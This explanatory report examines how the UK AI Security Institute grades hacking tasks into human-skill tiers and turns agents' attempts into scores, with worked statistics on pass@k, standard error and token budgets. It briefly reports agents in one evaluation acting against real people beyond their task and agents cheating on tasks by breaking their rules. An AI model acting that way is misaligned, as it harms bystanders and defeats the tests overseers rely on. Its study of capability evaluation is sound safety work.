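# How the UK AI Security Institute grades hacking tasks by human skill, and what the grades say about attackers

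## What AISI tests and why it describes tasks by human skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, including hacking. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name on 14 February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 AI systems, and that month it summarised two years of results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

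Some of AISI's access to models depends on an agreement by leading AI companies, made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, that governments should test their models before release. AISI then focused on two kinds of misuse, chemical and biological work and offensive hacking, and asked how far AI lowers the barriers to each for human attackers. Most of the cyber results it has published since then measure what a model can do by itself, which is a slightly different question. This difference accounts for much of the difficulty in interpreting those results.

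### Why a government tests models for hacking ability

AISI (2024) explained in an early update that it tests hacking ability because people could use advanced AI to carry out cyberattacks, including attacks on critical national infrastructure, the systems such as power and water that a country cannot do without. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of government that advises organisations on cyber security, judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of state and non-state actors the ability to break into systems. Security specialists call any such person or group a threat actor, whether it is a lone novice or a state intelligence agency.

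AISI tracks progress in AI cyber capability to help governments prepare, and it works with bodies such as the NCSC, which turn the findings into advice for businesses (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). AI companies use the findings when deciding whether and how to release a model, and national security partners use them too (the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). Much of the tests' value comes from their timing. Anyone can download an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards, and such models trail the best closed ones by some months, so testing today's closed models gives defenders a rough warning of what will soon circulate freely.

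The government has also recently begun to worry about AI agents that act without an attacker directing them. In October 2026, ministers announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the NCSC were working out how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Shortly before, during one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls and then resumed most of its testing, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

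### Tasks, agents and ranges

AISI's basic cyber test is what it calls a narrow cyber task, a self-contained exercise that tests one or a few skills, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. Many are capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, a format that security enthusiasts have long played competitively. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) explained that the player connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and scores by finding the flag, a string of text that the designer has hidden there.

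Suppose the server hosts a bakery's website. A customer who logs in can open receipt 1042, and the page's address includes that number. The site never checks whose receipt it is, so a player who changes 1042 to 1 sees the owner's receipt, where the designer has left the flag. A program can grade the task without human judgement by comparing the submitted string with the correct one. That suits AISI, which often gets access to a new model for only a short time before release.

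AISI commissioned its own tasks before adapting some from public competitions. Ghanem said this was because AISI had a clearer idea of the risks it wanted to model than the organisers of a hacking contest would have. The answers to public challenges may also be in a model's training data, because players publish their solutions.

A language model on its own only produces text, so to attempt a task it has to work as an agent, using tools in a loop. Software called a scaffold gives the model the goal and a list of tools, typically including a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. This continues without human help until the model submits a flag or uses up its token budget, the most text it may process in one attempt. In the bakery task, a capable agent would log in, read the page, notice the number in the address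 and try another.

Real break-ins are longer and messier than this. An attacker inside a company's network has to explore, follow leads that go nowhere, and use a password found on one machine to get into another. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack needs many linked steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ghanem stressed that, besides being longer than a CTF, a good range has a real network layout with parts that are isolated from each other, can contain red herrings and monitoring tools, and can require the attacker to cause an effect rather than find a string.

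### Four tiers named after people

AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four difficulty tiers according to the skill and experience a human would need to solve them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, defines the tiers. Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst, could typically solve a technical non-expert task. An apprentice task requires roughly one to three years of cybersecurity experience, a practitioner task three to ten years, and an expert task ten years or more.

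Naming tiers by human skill makes sense for an institute that reports to ministers. A model's score of 60% on a set of tasks means little to someone who doesn't know what the tasks were, and AISI mostly can't say, because it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Ministers and company boards therefore can't inspect the tasks to judge how alarming they are, and the tier name gives them an indication instead. It also describes difficulty in terms they already use. A company that hires security staff, for example, knows roughly how much people with ten years of experience are paid and how scarce they are.

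AISI's tier names are now used outside the institute. In December 2025 the government announced the Trends Report with a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Its first headline finding was that success on apprentice-level cyber security tasks had risen to around 50%, and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time. The release described that task as one "requiring up to 10 years of experience", whereas AISI's own report said more than ten years. A minimum had become a maximum, and the trade magazine Computer Weekly repeated the error. The error is small, but it suggests that people remember the experienced professional in the description better than the exact definition of the task.

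The same press release included a warning that the findings were not an assessment of real-world AI risks. AISI also wrote in the report itself that its evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact. So readers are mostly drawing their own conclusion when they go from "expert-level task" to "expert-level attacker", though the names make it a natural one to draw.

### Uplift and replacement

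People who take that step may be worried about uplift, which is how much more a weak attacker could do with the model than without it. Or they may be worried about replacement, which is whether the model could do work that an attacker would otherwise need a skilled person to do. The statement "The model performs at expert level" seems to address both worries.

They call for different experiments. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early statement of its methods, lists human uplift evaluations separately from evaluations of agents. An uplift study measures the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. In biology, AISI reported that non-experts who used frontier models to write laboratory protocols for one virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared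 with a group that had only the internet. Ghanem described the equivalent for hacking as a study with human participants who represent the threat actor in question. A tier score records what an agent did alone, with no human participants or comparison group, so it is fairly direct evidence about replacement on tasks of that kind but only indirect evidence about uplift.

The answers can differ in either direction. A model that never finishes a hard task alone might still explain error messages and suggest what to try next, and a patient novice could make a lot of progress with that help. A state agency with hundreds of experts, on the other hand, might learn nothing new from a model that solves expert tasks unaided, but it would gain capacity and speed. In its work on criminal misuse, AISI similarly distinguishes AI that improves criminals' tactics from AI that automates crime and extends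 it to more targets.

As models become more autonomous, the two worries start to merge, because a novice could in principle hand the whole job to a model. In practice, the novice would still have to get hold of the model, get past its safeguards and point it at a worthwhile target. AISI's hardest range test so far left out those obstacles. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is a striking result about replacing human attackers, but AISI did not measure how much the models could help one, as Zorz (2026) pointed out in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

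### From a tier score to an attacker

In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's model succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. A company director would have to make five assumptions to conclude from this score that any criminal with access to the model can now get expert hacking help whenever they want it, though that conclusion might be right.

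1. Experts graded the tasks correctly. If a bright apprentice could solve many of the tasks in the expert tier, then 73% is a score on something easier than the name implies.
2. The model's score at the tier is reliable. AISI let the model process up to 50 million tokens in each attempt and averaged five attempts. The director needs the figure to reflect the model's ability, and not mainly the budget, the scaffold or the luck of a small set of tasks.
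3. What is hard for people is hard for models. When a person solves an expert-level problem, an employer can reasonably assume that the person can also do the easier parts of the job. The same assumption about a model needs its own evidence. AISI itself has noted that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly and easily completes others that humans find hard.
4. Solving tasks means being able to attack. A narrow task tests a skill in isolation, on a system that somebody built to be breakable. The director is thinking about a whole operation against a company that may notice it.
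5. Skill is what attackers lack. If criminals are short of something else, such as a way to turn stolen access into money, then a cheap supply of skill changes less than the director fears.

AISI does not vouch for this whole chain. In the April evaluation, it based its claim about attacks on the model's performance on a range, not on the tiers, and limited that claim to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker had already entered. The NCSC also had range results when it issued its December call to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

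A weak link would not show that the director can relax either, because some errors make models look less dangerous than they are. For comparisons over time, AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what recent models can do. An attacker with a larger budget would not face that limit. The links also rest on different kinds of evidence, from the judgement of the people who grade tasks to the records of real intrusions, so the sections below test them one at a time, beginning with the grading.

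## How the four tiers are defined and how tasks are placed in them

AISI had no tiers when it first published cyber results in May 2024. It used 83 tasks from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University contest for high-school students, and 12 from CSAW, a New York University contest for university students. It judged difficulty by the audience that the organisers had chosen for each contest. AISI reported that models could solve simple high-school challenges but struggled with the university ones.

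AISI also commissioned ten private challenges from experts for that test. These weren't written for students, so AISI couldn't grade them by the level of student they were meant for. By the end of 2024, private tasks made up most of the suite, and AISI had its own difficulty scale.

### A scale that once had seven levels

In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, published joint tests of two new models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The UK suite in the o1 report had 47 tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Fifteen came from CSAW, and offensive security specialists inside and outside AISI had written the other 32 privately.

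The scale in that report runs from 0 to 6. Level 0 means no cybersecurity skill in the area the task tests. Levels 1 to 4 are today's four tiers, and levels 5 and 6 are the skills of a "moderately resourced" and a "well-resourced" nation state. AISI had no tasks at levels 5 and 6. It explained that the sophistication and resources of state operations make it inherently difficult to build automated tests of them. A year later, in the Trends Report, AISI used only the four tiers.

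| Tier | December 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Tasks in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no security knowledge, some technical expertise (a software engineer) | – | Technical background, limited security experience (a data analyst) | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | Under 1 year | Roughly 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | – | 3–10 years | 19 |
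| Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of different cyber domains | 10 years or more | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI first defined the apprentice tier as one to three years of expertise, changed it to under one year in the Trends Report, and returned to roughly one to three in July 2026. The Trends Report isn't quite consistent on this point, since it elsewhere describes the tasks that models could barely do two years earlier as needing one year of expertise. The most likely explanation is loose wording in a summary for general readers, because the definitions before and after it agree.

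The difference still affects how to read the headline that models complete apprentice tasks about half the time. These are tasks for someone in the first months of a first security job under one definition, but for someone who may have nearly three years' experience under the other. AISI has not announced moving any tasks between tiers, so the two definitions probably describe the same results.

The example of a technical non-expert has also changed, from a software engineer to a data analyst. One level 1 task in the 2024 report is to reverse engineer an obfuscated program in assembly, the language closest to a processor's own instructions. A software engineer could probably work through it with a manual, but many data analysts have never seen assembly. None of the definitions sets a time limit or specifies whether the person may look things up, yet an analyst with a month and a search engine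 can do much more than the same analyst in an afternoon.

The suite has become harder over time. In 2024 most tasks were at the two lowest tiers, few were at practitioner level and only two were at expert level. The July 2026 figures in the table cover 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks, a subset that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones. AISI did not give the tiers of the other 26 in that post. The subset has eight expert tasks, four times as many as in 2024 but still very few for the tier that attracts the most attention. One wrongly graded task could move a model's score at that level by as much as 12.5 percentage points.

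### What the graders judge

According to AISI's 2024 report, the person who wrote each task, or adapted it from a public contest, proposed its rating. An in-house cybersecurity researcher then calibrated the ratings to make them consistent across the suite. The reviewers also had information about how human contestants did on the 15 CSAW tasks, but the 32 private tasks had no contest record, so their ratings relied on professional judgement.

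The reviewers were judging "the expected level of capability an actor would need to solve a challenge", as US AISI and UK AISI put it, and they judged it separately for each kind of skill. AISI had drawn up a list of nine:

- finding vulnerabilities
- exploiting vulnerabilities
- social engineering (gaining access by deceiving people)
- writing and using malicious code
- network operations
- mastery of operating systems
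- knowledge of critical national infrastructure
- planning an attack
- executing an attack

A reviewer gave the task a level in each area it tested and no level in the others. The bakery website task from the previous section, where the player changes a receipt number in the page's address, would probably have received a 1 for finding vulnerabilities, perhaps a 1 for exploiting them, and no level for malicious code or social engineering.

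Real tasks in the suite have less uniform scores. In one, the agent has to break out of a "chroot jail", a restriction that makes one folder look like the whole file system. Reviewers gave this task a 2 for exploitation, a 2 for operating systems and a 1 for network operations. In another, the agent exploits an insecure terminal to get login credentials, then uses them against a target machine. That task got a 2 for finding vulnerabilities and a 1 in each of three other areas.

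In 2024, a phrase like "practitioner-level task" meant practitioner level in one named area, and AISI warned that the same task might have a higher rating in another. By July 2026, each task counted towards one tier only. AISI has not published how it combines several ratings into one, and the method can change a task's tier. The terminal task would be an apprentice task if AISI used the highest rating, but its average of 1.25 would place it with the technical non-experts. Neither rule accounts for the solver needing all four skills together, and people who are competent in four areas are scarcer than people who are competent in one.

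AISI gives its agents very little information about a task, to keep the difficulty at the intended level. In one example prompt, AISI tells the agent that the flag is at a certain web address and asks whether the agent can find it. AISI cut down the instructions where human contestants might have had fuller ones. The contestants' results may therefore come from slightly easier versions of some CSAW tasks, and a reviewer who relied on those results without adjusting them would have rated the tasks' difficulty too low.

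A larger gap is that AISI has not published how many people graded the tasks, how often they agreed, or what happened when the calibrating researcher and the task's author disagreed. It has published such a figure elsewhere. In the May 2024 post, AISI reported how far human graders agreed about models' answers to chemistry and biology questions, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

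kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. AISI's human graders reached 0.8 with each other.

Correcting for chance agreement would make a substantial difference for the tiers. Two people who assigned tiers at random, in the proportions of the July 2026 suite, would agree on about 28% of tasks. If two real graders agreed on 60% of them, their kappa would therefore be only about 0.44. Without a figure of this kind, an outsider can't tell whether most specialists would draw the line between practitioner and expert in the same place, or whether the line mainly reflects the view of the person who did the calibrating.

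AISI could check its grading against how long tasks take people. In a May 2026 post, it reported that it had timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks, and it described such timings as a more objective measure of difficulty than the alternatives. If the tiers are sound, expert tasks should usually take experts longer than practitioner tasks do, but AISI did not break the times down by tier in that post. The check would be imperfect anyway, because a task can require rare knowledge and still take someone who has it only ten minutes.

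### Years of experience as a measure of skill

Even if the graders agree perfectly, the tier still describes a task by a person's years in a profession, and people whose job is to measure skill in that profession have moved away from counting years.

AISI's definitions would class someone with a decade of experience as an expert, but *Measuring Cybersecurity Workforce Capabilities* (2022) objects to judging skill by time served. The study comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose NICE programme maintains a standard description of cybersecurity jobs and their tasks. Congress had directed NIST to assess how well anyone could measure a person's ability to do those tasks. NIST argued that the field changes so quickly that someone new to an entry-level job may have more current knowledge and skill in an area than a colleague with ten years' experience.

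NIST also pointed out that people develop ability outside the traditional routes, which matters even more for attackers than for employees. The 2024 definition specifies professional experience for an apprentice, so it isn't clear where to place a nineteen-year-old who has spent five years playing capture-the-flag contests but has never worked professionally.

Many of the scales NIST examined rely on how much supervision a person needs and how complicated the work is. NIST recommended that NICE model its scale on the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), which employers use internationally. SFIA has seven levels of responsibility, from "follow" at the bottom to "set strategy, inspire, mobilise" at the top, and defines them by autonomy, influence, complexity, business skills and knowledge. The SFIA Foundation (2021), the non-profit that owns the framework, has sorted the UK Cyber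 Security Council's specialisms into these levels. NIST's *Identifying Proficiency* (2026) describes the approach as emphasising practical skills and work experience rather than only academic knowledge or time in the field.

NICE and SFIA have since mapped each NICE job to the SFIA levels it typically covers. The SFIA Foundation's prototype of that mapping places vulnerability analysis, probably the nearest job to many of AISI's tasks, at levels 2 to 5. A person at level 2 assists others under routine supervision, while a person at level 5 gives authoritative guidance and is accountable for significant pieces of work from start to finish.

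AISI's terms also have other meanings elsewhere in the UK government. The *Skill Level Definitions* page on the government's security website lists four levels, and the top two are "practitioner" and "expert". A practitioner shares knowledge of a skill with others and defines the right tools for the setting. An expert is a recognised specialist who advises and leads. The definitions don't mention years of experience, so a civil servant who knows this scale could easily misread AISI's.

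AISI need not adopt SFIA's levels, because a capture-the-flag task has no supervisor, colleagues or budget and could not test whether somebody can set an organisation's strategy. NIST's objection is also about rating people, while AISI rates tasks and qualifies its ratings with "roughly" and "typically". If most of the people who can solve a task have worked in security for ten years, "ten years or more" is a fair description of it, even if some newcomers can also solve it.

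The description doesn't imply that most people with ten years' experience could solve the task. Someone who has spent those years writing security policy or responding to incidents may have no idea how to exploit a flaw in a browser. NIST similarly notes that a leader's job may not require much technical expertise. The name "expert" may therefore understate the difficulty of some tasks, because a large share of the people whom an employer would call experts couldn't solve them.

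Two of the workforce criteria, complexity and the amount of guidance, would carry over to tasks quite well. NIST describes a three-level scale that a group of federal agencies tried out for interview questions. At the lowest level, a person handles simple, routine situations with frequent and specific instructions. At the highest, a person handles novel, ambiguous and unstructured situations with little or no guidance. AISI's graders could record whether each task calls for a standard technique or a new one, and how much guidance the prompt gives. Readers would learn more about what a model had done from that than from the years of experience a hypothetical person would need.

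### Whether AISI treats a tier as a type of attacker

AISI came closest to doing so in 2024. It defined the levels by what an "actor" would need, and in security writing that word usually means a threat actor. It named the top two levels after states. It also linked the skill areas to stages of an attack, noting, for example, that finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and social engineering are relevant to initially getting into a network. The seven-level scale looks very much like a ranking of attackers, with some tasks attached to the lower levels.

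Even then, AISI warned that there was no guarantee the tasks "reflect realistic workflows for the indicated actors". The levels did indicate actors, but the tasks might not resemble what those actors spend their time on. AISI added that automated tests are limited in showing how real threat actors might use a model, so it would seek to run studies with human participants.

Since then AISI has moved further from defining the levels by type of attacker. In the Trends Report, it defined them by the skill and experience that "a human" would need and no longer mentioned states. In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI cautioned that even expert-level tasks test specific skills only in isolation. In May it noted that its narrow tasks cover only some of the abilities relevant to real attacks. In these publications AISI writes that a model completed expert-level tasks, but does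 not write that the model is equivalent to an expert or to any class of attacker.

The definition grades a task by the kind of person who could be expected to complete it, which doesn't imply that an attacker who completes the task has that person's general skill. A medical exam might include a question that only a cardiologist could be expected to answer. A student who answers it correctly has shown that they can answer that question, but nobody would let them treat patients because of it. Inferring general skill from one answer is often reasonable for people, but only because someone who can answer an obscure cardiology question has usually learned a lot of ordinary cardiology too.

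AISI is partly responsible for the inference, though. It could have numbered the tiers, and it did use a plainer name, "task difficulty levels", for the separate, complexity-based grades it gives to steps in one of its cyber ranges.

### Gradings that use a clock or the state of the target

Government testers have also used gradings that don't depend on a specialist's opinion of who could solve a task. For its half of the o1 test, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level contests. Each task comes with a first solve time, measured from the start of the contest until the first team solved it. The times range from 2 to 1,494 minutes, or nearly 25 hours.

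A first solve time is recorded, so two people who look it up will get the same number. It also distinguishes between tasks that AISI would put in the same tier. But it measures only the fastest team on the day. Team sizes varied between contests, and for one contest the record covers only the top eight teams. A team may also have left a task until late because it was busy with others, which would make the task look harder than it was. The US institute called contestants' performance a rough and noisy proxy for human difficulty. It also asked specialists, including some from the National Security Agency, to read the models' attempts and judge how difficult and realistic the tasks were.

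A first solve time also requires a contest. AISI's private tasks have never been used in one, and doing so would expose the solutions that AISI wants to keep out of training data. For those tasks, the realistic alternative to expert opinion is to pay people to attempt them, as AISI has partly done.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, has a different kind of scale, which records how far a model gets in turning a known vulnerability into a working attack. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model first has to reach the flawed code and make it crash. It may then gain the ability to read and change memory that should be off limits, and after that to redirect the program's flow of instructions. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code they like on the target. UK AISI and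 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US institute, included ExploitBench in their joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

These stages describe what has happened to the target, so there is much less room for graders to disagree. They also show how far each attack got, which a single percentage does not. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall but reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average. For someone worried about attacks, whether a model can crash a browser or take it over matters far more than whether the task would suit a person with three years' experience or ten.

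However, the stages don't show how scarce the human skill is at each stage, and a minister would need a specialist to explain why control of memory is alarming. They also cover only one activity on one piece of software, and they begin after somebody has found the vulnerability. AISI's suite includes cryptography, web exploitation and reverse engineering, and it's hard to see what common set of stages would fit all of them.

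To compare models overall in the same assessment, UK AISI and CAISI did not use human difficulty at all. They combined results from several tests using a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On this scale, a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that had an even chance at a task would then solve it about 91% of the time. In this kind of method, a task is hard if capable models fail at it, regardless of how hard a human specialist would find it.

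AISI could publish more than one of these grades for the same task. For example, it could report a result on "a practitioner task that ends with control of the target machine". This would keep the human comparison and add what an attacker would gain by solving the task, without revealing how the task works.

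## How a model earns a score at a tier

After AISI places a task in a tier, it turns a model's attempts at the task into a percentage. It decides how many attempts the model gets, how long each can last, what software the model works through, and whether one success in ten attempts counts as a tenth of a solved task or a whole one. These choices can change the same model's score by tens of percentage points.

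### One attempt at one task

In the bakery task from the first section, where the flag is on the owner's receipt, the agent starts in a sealed-off software environment called a container. The container runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking tools. In their joint tests of 2024, US AISI and UK AISI gave agents a command line, a way to run Python, commands for creating and editing files, and Ghidra, a tool that translates compiled software back into readable code.

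At every step of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the task, the list of tools and a record of every command so far with its result. The agent submits a candidate flag through a checking tool. For most tasks in 2024, the attempt ended after one submission, whether or not the flag was correct. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more generous rule in AISI's later tests with large budgets, where the model learns whether it has solved the task. An attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked, so this rule doesn't make the test much less realistic.

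The scaffold resends the record to the model at each step, so total token use grows faster than the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then by the 70th step the model has read 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 70,000 tokens. That is about 2.5 million, the whole budget that AISI allows when it compares models over time. In longer attempts, the scaffold replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes.

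A model gets no credit for partial progress if it doesn't capture the flag. Before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, staff at the UK institute watched the model work on a task called "My Place", which requires exploiting three vulnerabilities. US AISI and UK AISI reported that the model consistently found two of them but showed no sign of being able to exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. On the automated test, it would have scored zero, the same as if it had found none.

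An agent can also get a flag by breaking the rules of the task, so AISI staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a score, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The score may not describe the publicly available product. In cyber tests in July 2026, AISI switched off the developers' filters against dangerous use and gave the agents internet access, to see what a capable attacker might get out of the model.

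### Average success and pass@k

A model doesn't do the same thing every time, so AISI repeats each task. For the Trends Report, AISI normally ran ten attempts per task. It calculated the model's success rate on each task, then averaged those rates across the tasks. A model that solves one task in three of ten attempts and another in nine of ten would score 60% on the pair.

In the joint tests of 2024, the headline figures followed a different rule, pass@10. This is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in ten attempts. If a model has the same chance p of solving every task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then on average:

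pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, its chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%. It therefore scores 20% on average success and about 89% on pass@10.

The gap is rarely that large in practice, because some tasks are so easy or so hard for a model that ten attempts give the same result as one. A model that always solved one fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest would score 20% under both rules. OpenAI's o1 was closer to this pattern when the US institute tested it on the public Cybench tasks, averaging 35% per attempt and 45% on pass@10.

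Still, two models with the same pass@10 score can have very different average success rates. US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 and an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a handful of apprentice-level tasks that required mastery of operating systems. Both models scored 60% on pass@10, but the average success rate was 60% for o1 and 13% for the older Claude, so someone using the older model would have needed many more attempts.

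Which rule is better depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The two institutes chose pass@10 because a user can often check easily whether the agent has succeeded, and try again if it hasn't. That fits an attacker looking for flaws in a copy of software on their own computer. An attacker probing a company's live server may set off an alarm on the first failed attempt, so the average is more useful in that case.

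People also tend to leave out the rule when they summarise results. The official overview, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reported that the model could solve 36% of apprentice tasks, but did not mention that a task counted as solved if one attempt in ten had worked.

### How large the statistical error is

AISI's tasks are a small selection from all the tasks that experts might have written for a tier. With a different selection, the score would have been different. The December 2024 report estimates how different with the standard error:

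standard error = standard deviation of the task scores ÷ √(N − 1)

Suppose N, the number of tasks, is eight, as in the expert tier of AISI's July 2026 comparison, and a model always solves six of them and never solves the other two. Its average is 75%. The standard deviation of six ones and two zeros is 0.433, and dividing by the square root of 7 (N − 1) gives a standard error of 0.164, or about 16 percentage points. (In its other reports AISI divides by the square root of N, which would make it 15.) A rough 95% range extends two standard errors either way, from 42% to 108%. The upper end is impossible, which shows how crude the formula is with so few tasks.

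Even if AISI ran each of these eight tasks a thousand times, the error would still be 16 points, because it comes from the choice of tasks. To reduce it to 5 points with the same proportion of successes, AISI would need about 76 expert tasks, more than the 70 tasks across all tiers in that comparison.

The formula breaks down when a model solves every task. The standard deviation is then zero, so the calculated error is also zero, even though the score is still uncertain. A model that could solve only 70% of all possible expert tasks would still have about a 6% chance of solving all eight tasks in the test.

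The small number of apprentice tasks has already made scores confusing to compare. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% at that tier in the November 2024 report and 46% in the December one, where it served as a comparison for o1. US AISI and UK AISI counted 14 apprentice tasks in November and 13 in December. The percentages match 5 out of 14 and 6 out of 13, so one more solved task and one fewer task in the total were enough to raise the score by ten points.

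### The scores in order

| When | Model | Tier | Score | Scoring rule | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Best tested | Apprentice | Under 9% | Average success | 2.5 million tokens |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Technical non-expert | 90% | Pass@10 | Number of messages |
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Apprentice | 36% | Pass@10 | Number of messages |
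| December 2024 | o1 | Technical non-expert | 79% | Pass@10 | Number of messages |
| December 2024 | o1 | Apprentice | 46% | Pass@10 | Number of messages |
| December 2025 | Best tested | Apprentice | 50% | Average success | 2.5 million tokens |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert | 73% | Average success | 50 million tokens |

The dates are publication dates, except for late 2023. The late 2023 and December 2025 figures come from the Trends Report. The token limit listed beside them is inferred from a chart that AISI published in April 2026, which covers models since November 2022 on the two lower tiers and gives 2.5 million tokens for all of them. No model had completed an expert-tier task before April 2025.

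The o1 report from US AISI and UK AISI gives two different scores for o1 at the apprentice tier, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. The summary is probably right, because the detailed results refer to 13 tasks, and 6 out of 13 is 46%, while no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%.

o1's 46% on apprentice tasks and the Trends Report's 50% were scored by different rules. The 46% counts a task as solved if the model succeeds once in ten attempts, while the 50% is an average over all attempts. o1's average must therefore have been 46% or lower, and was probably lower, so comparing the two figures directly probably understates how much models improved during 2025. A change in the scoring rule also accounts for some of the apparent fourfold rise from under 9% in late 2023 to 36% a year later.

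The figures within the Trends Report are comparable with each other. They show average success on apprentice tasks rising from under 9% in late 2023 to just over 10% in early 2024 and 50% by the end of 2025. The series probably still overstates the models' success slightly, because AISI plots the best result so far at each date, and the best of several noisy results is likely to include some luck.

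The 73% for Mythos Preview can't go on the same line, because it is for a different tier and AISI allowed 20 times as many tokens per attempt. In April AISI ran the two lower tiers with 2.5 million tokens and the two upper tiers with 50 million, so even one model's apprentice and expert scores can't safely be compared. A model could in principle do better on the harder tasks because it had more tokens to work with. AISI also cut the number of attempts from ten to five for newer models, but that matters much less because the score is an average, and fewer attempts make an average noisier without pushing it up or down. If the score were pass@k, the cut would matter more, since pass@5 is systematically lower than pass@10.

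### What more tokens buy

Until late 2025, a small token budget had little effect on the results, because models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from an error, and extra tokens did little to help after that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this had changed. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, gave models far larger budgets than testers normally allow and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens. In AISI's half of the work, raising the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million let the models solve roughly another 8% of the tasks.

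Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gave the example of a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens, which might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one would add a little over 5 points, and the next 5 points would require 100 million tokens. There is no natural budget at which to stop a test, so any single score depends on the budget the tester chose.

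McFadyen and colleagues looked for the token budget at which the gains end. They used AISI's results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with five attempts each. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, which meant gaining at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. That threshold is low. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes would be enough to pass it. The finding shows that 50 million tokens isn't a ceiling, but some of the models may have been very close to theirs.

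A token cap affects the upper tiers most. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), the tokens an agent needs for a task rise with the time a skilled person would need, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. That is presumably why AISI reserved its larger budget for practitioner and expert tasks in April. An expert score at 2.5 million tokens wouldn't distinguish tasks the model couldn't do from tasks it ran out of tokens to finish.

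The cap also narrows the gap between old and new models, because newer ones get more out of extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated two ways a newer model can raise its average. It can solve tasks that older models couldn't, which they counted only if the model succeeded at least twice in five attempts, or it can solve the same tasks more consistently. Newer models did both on AISI's tasks, with the largest gains on the hardest ones. An average doesn't show which of the two happened. It also hides losses. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

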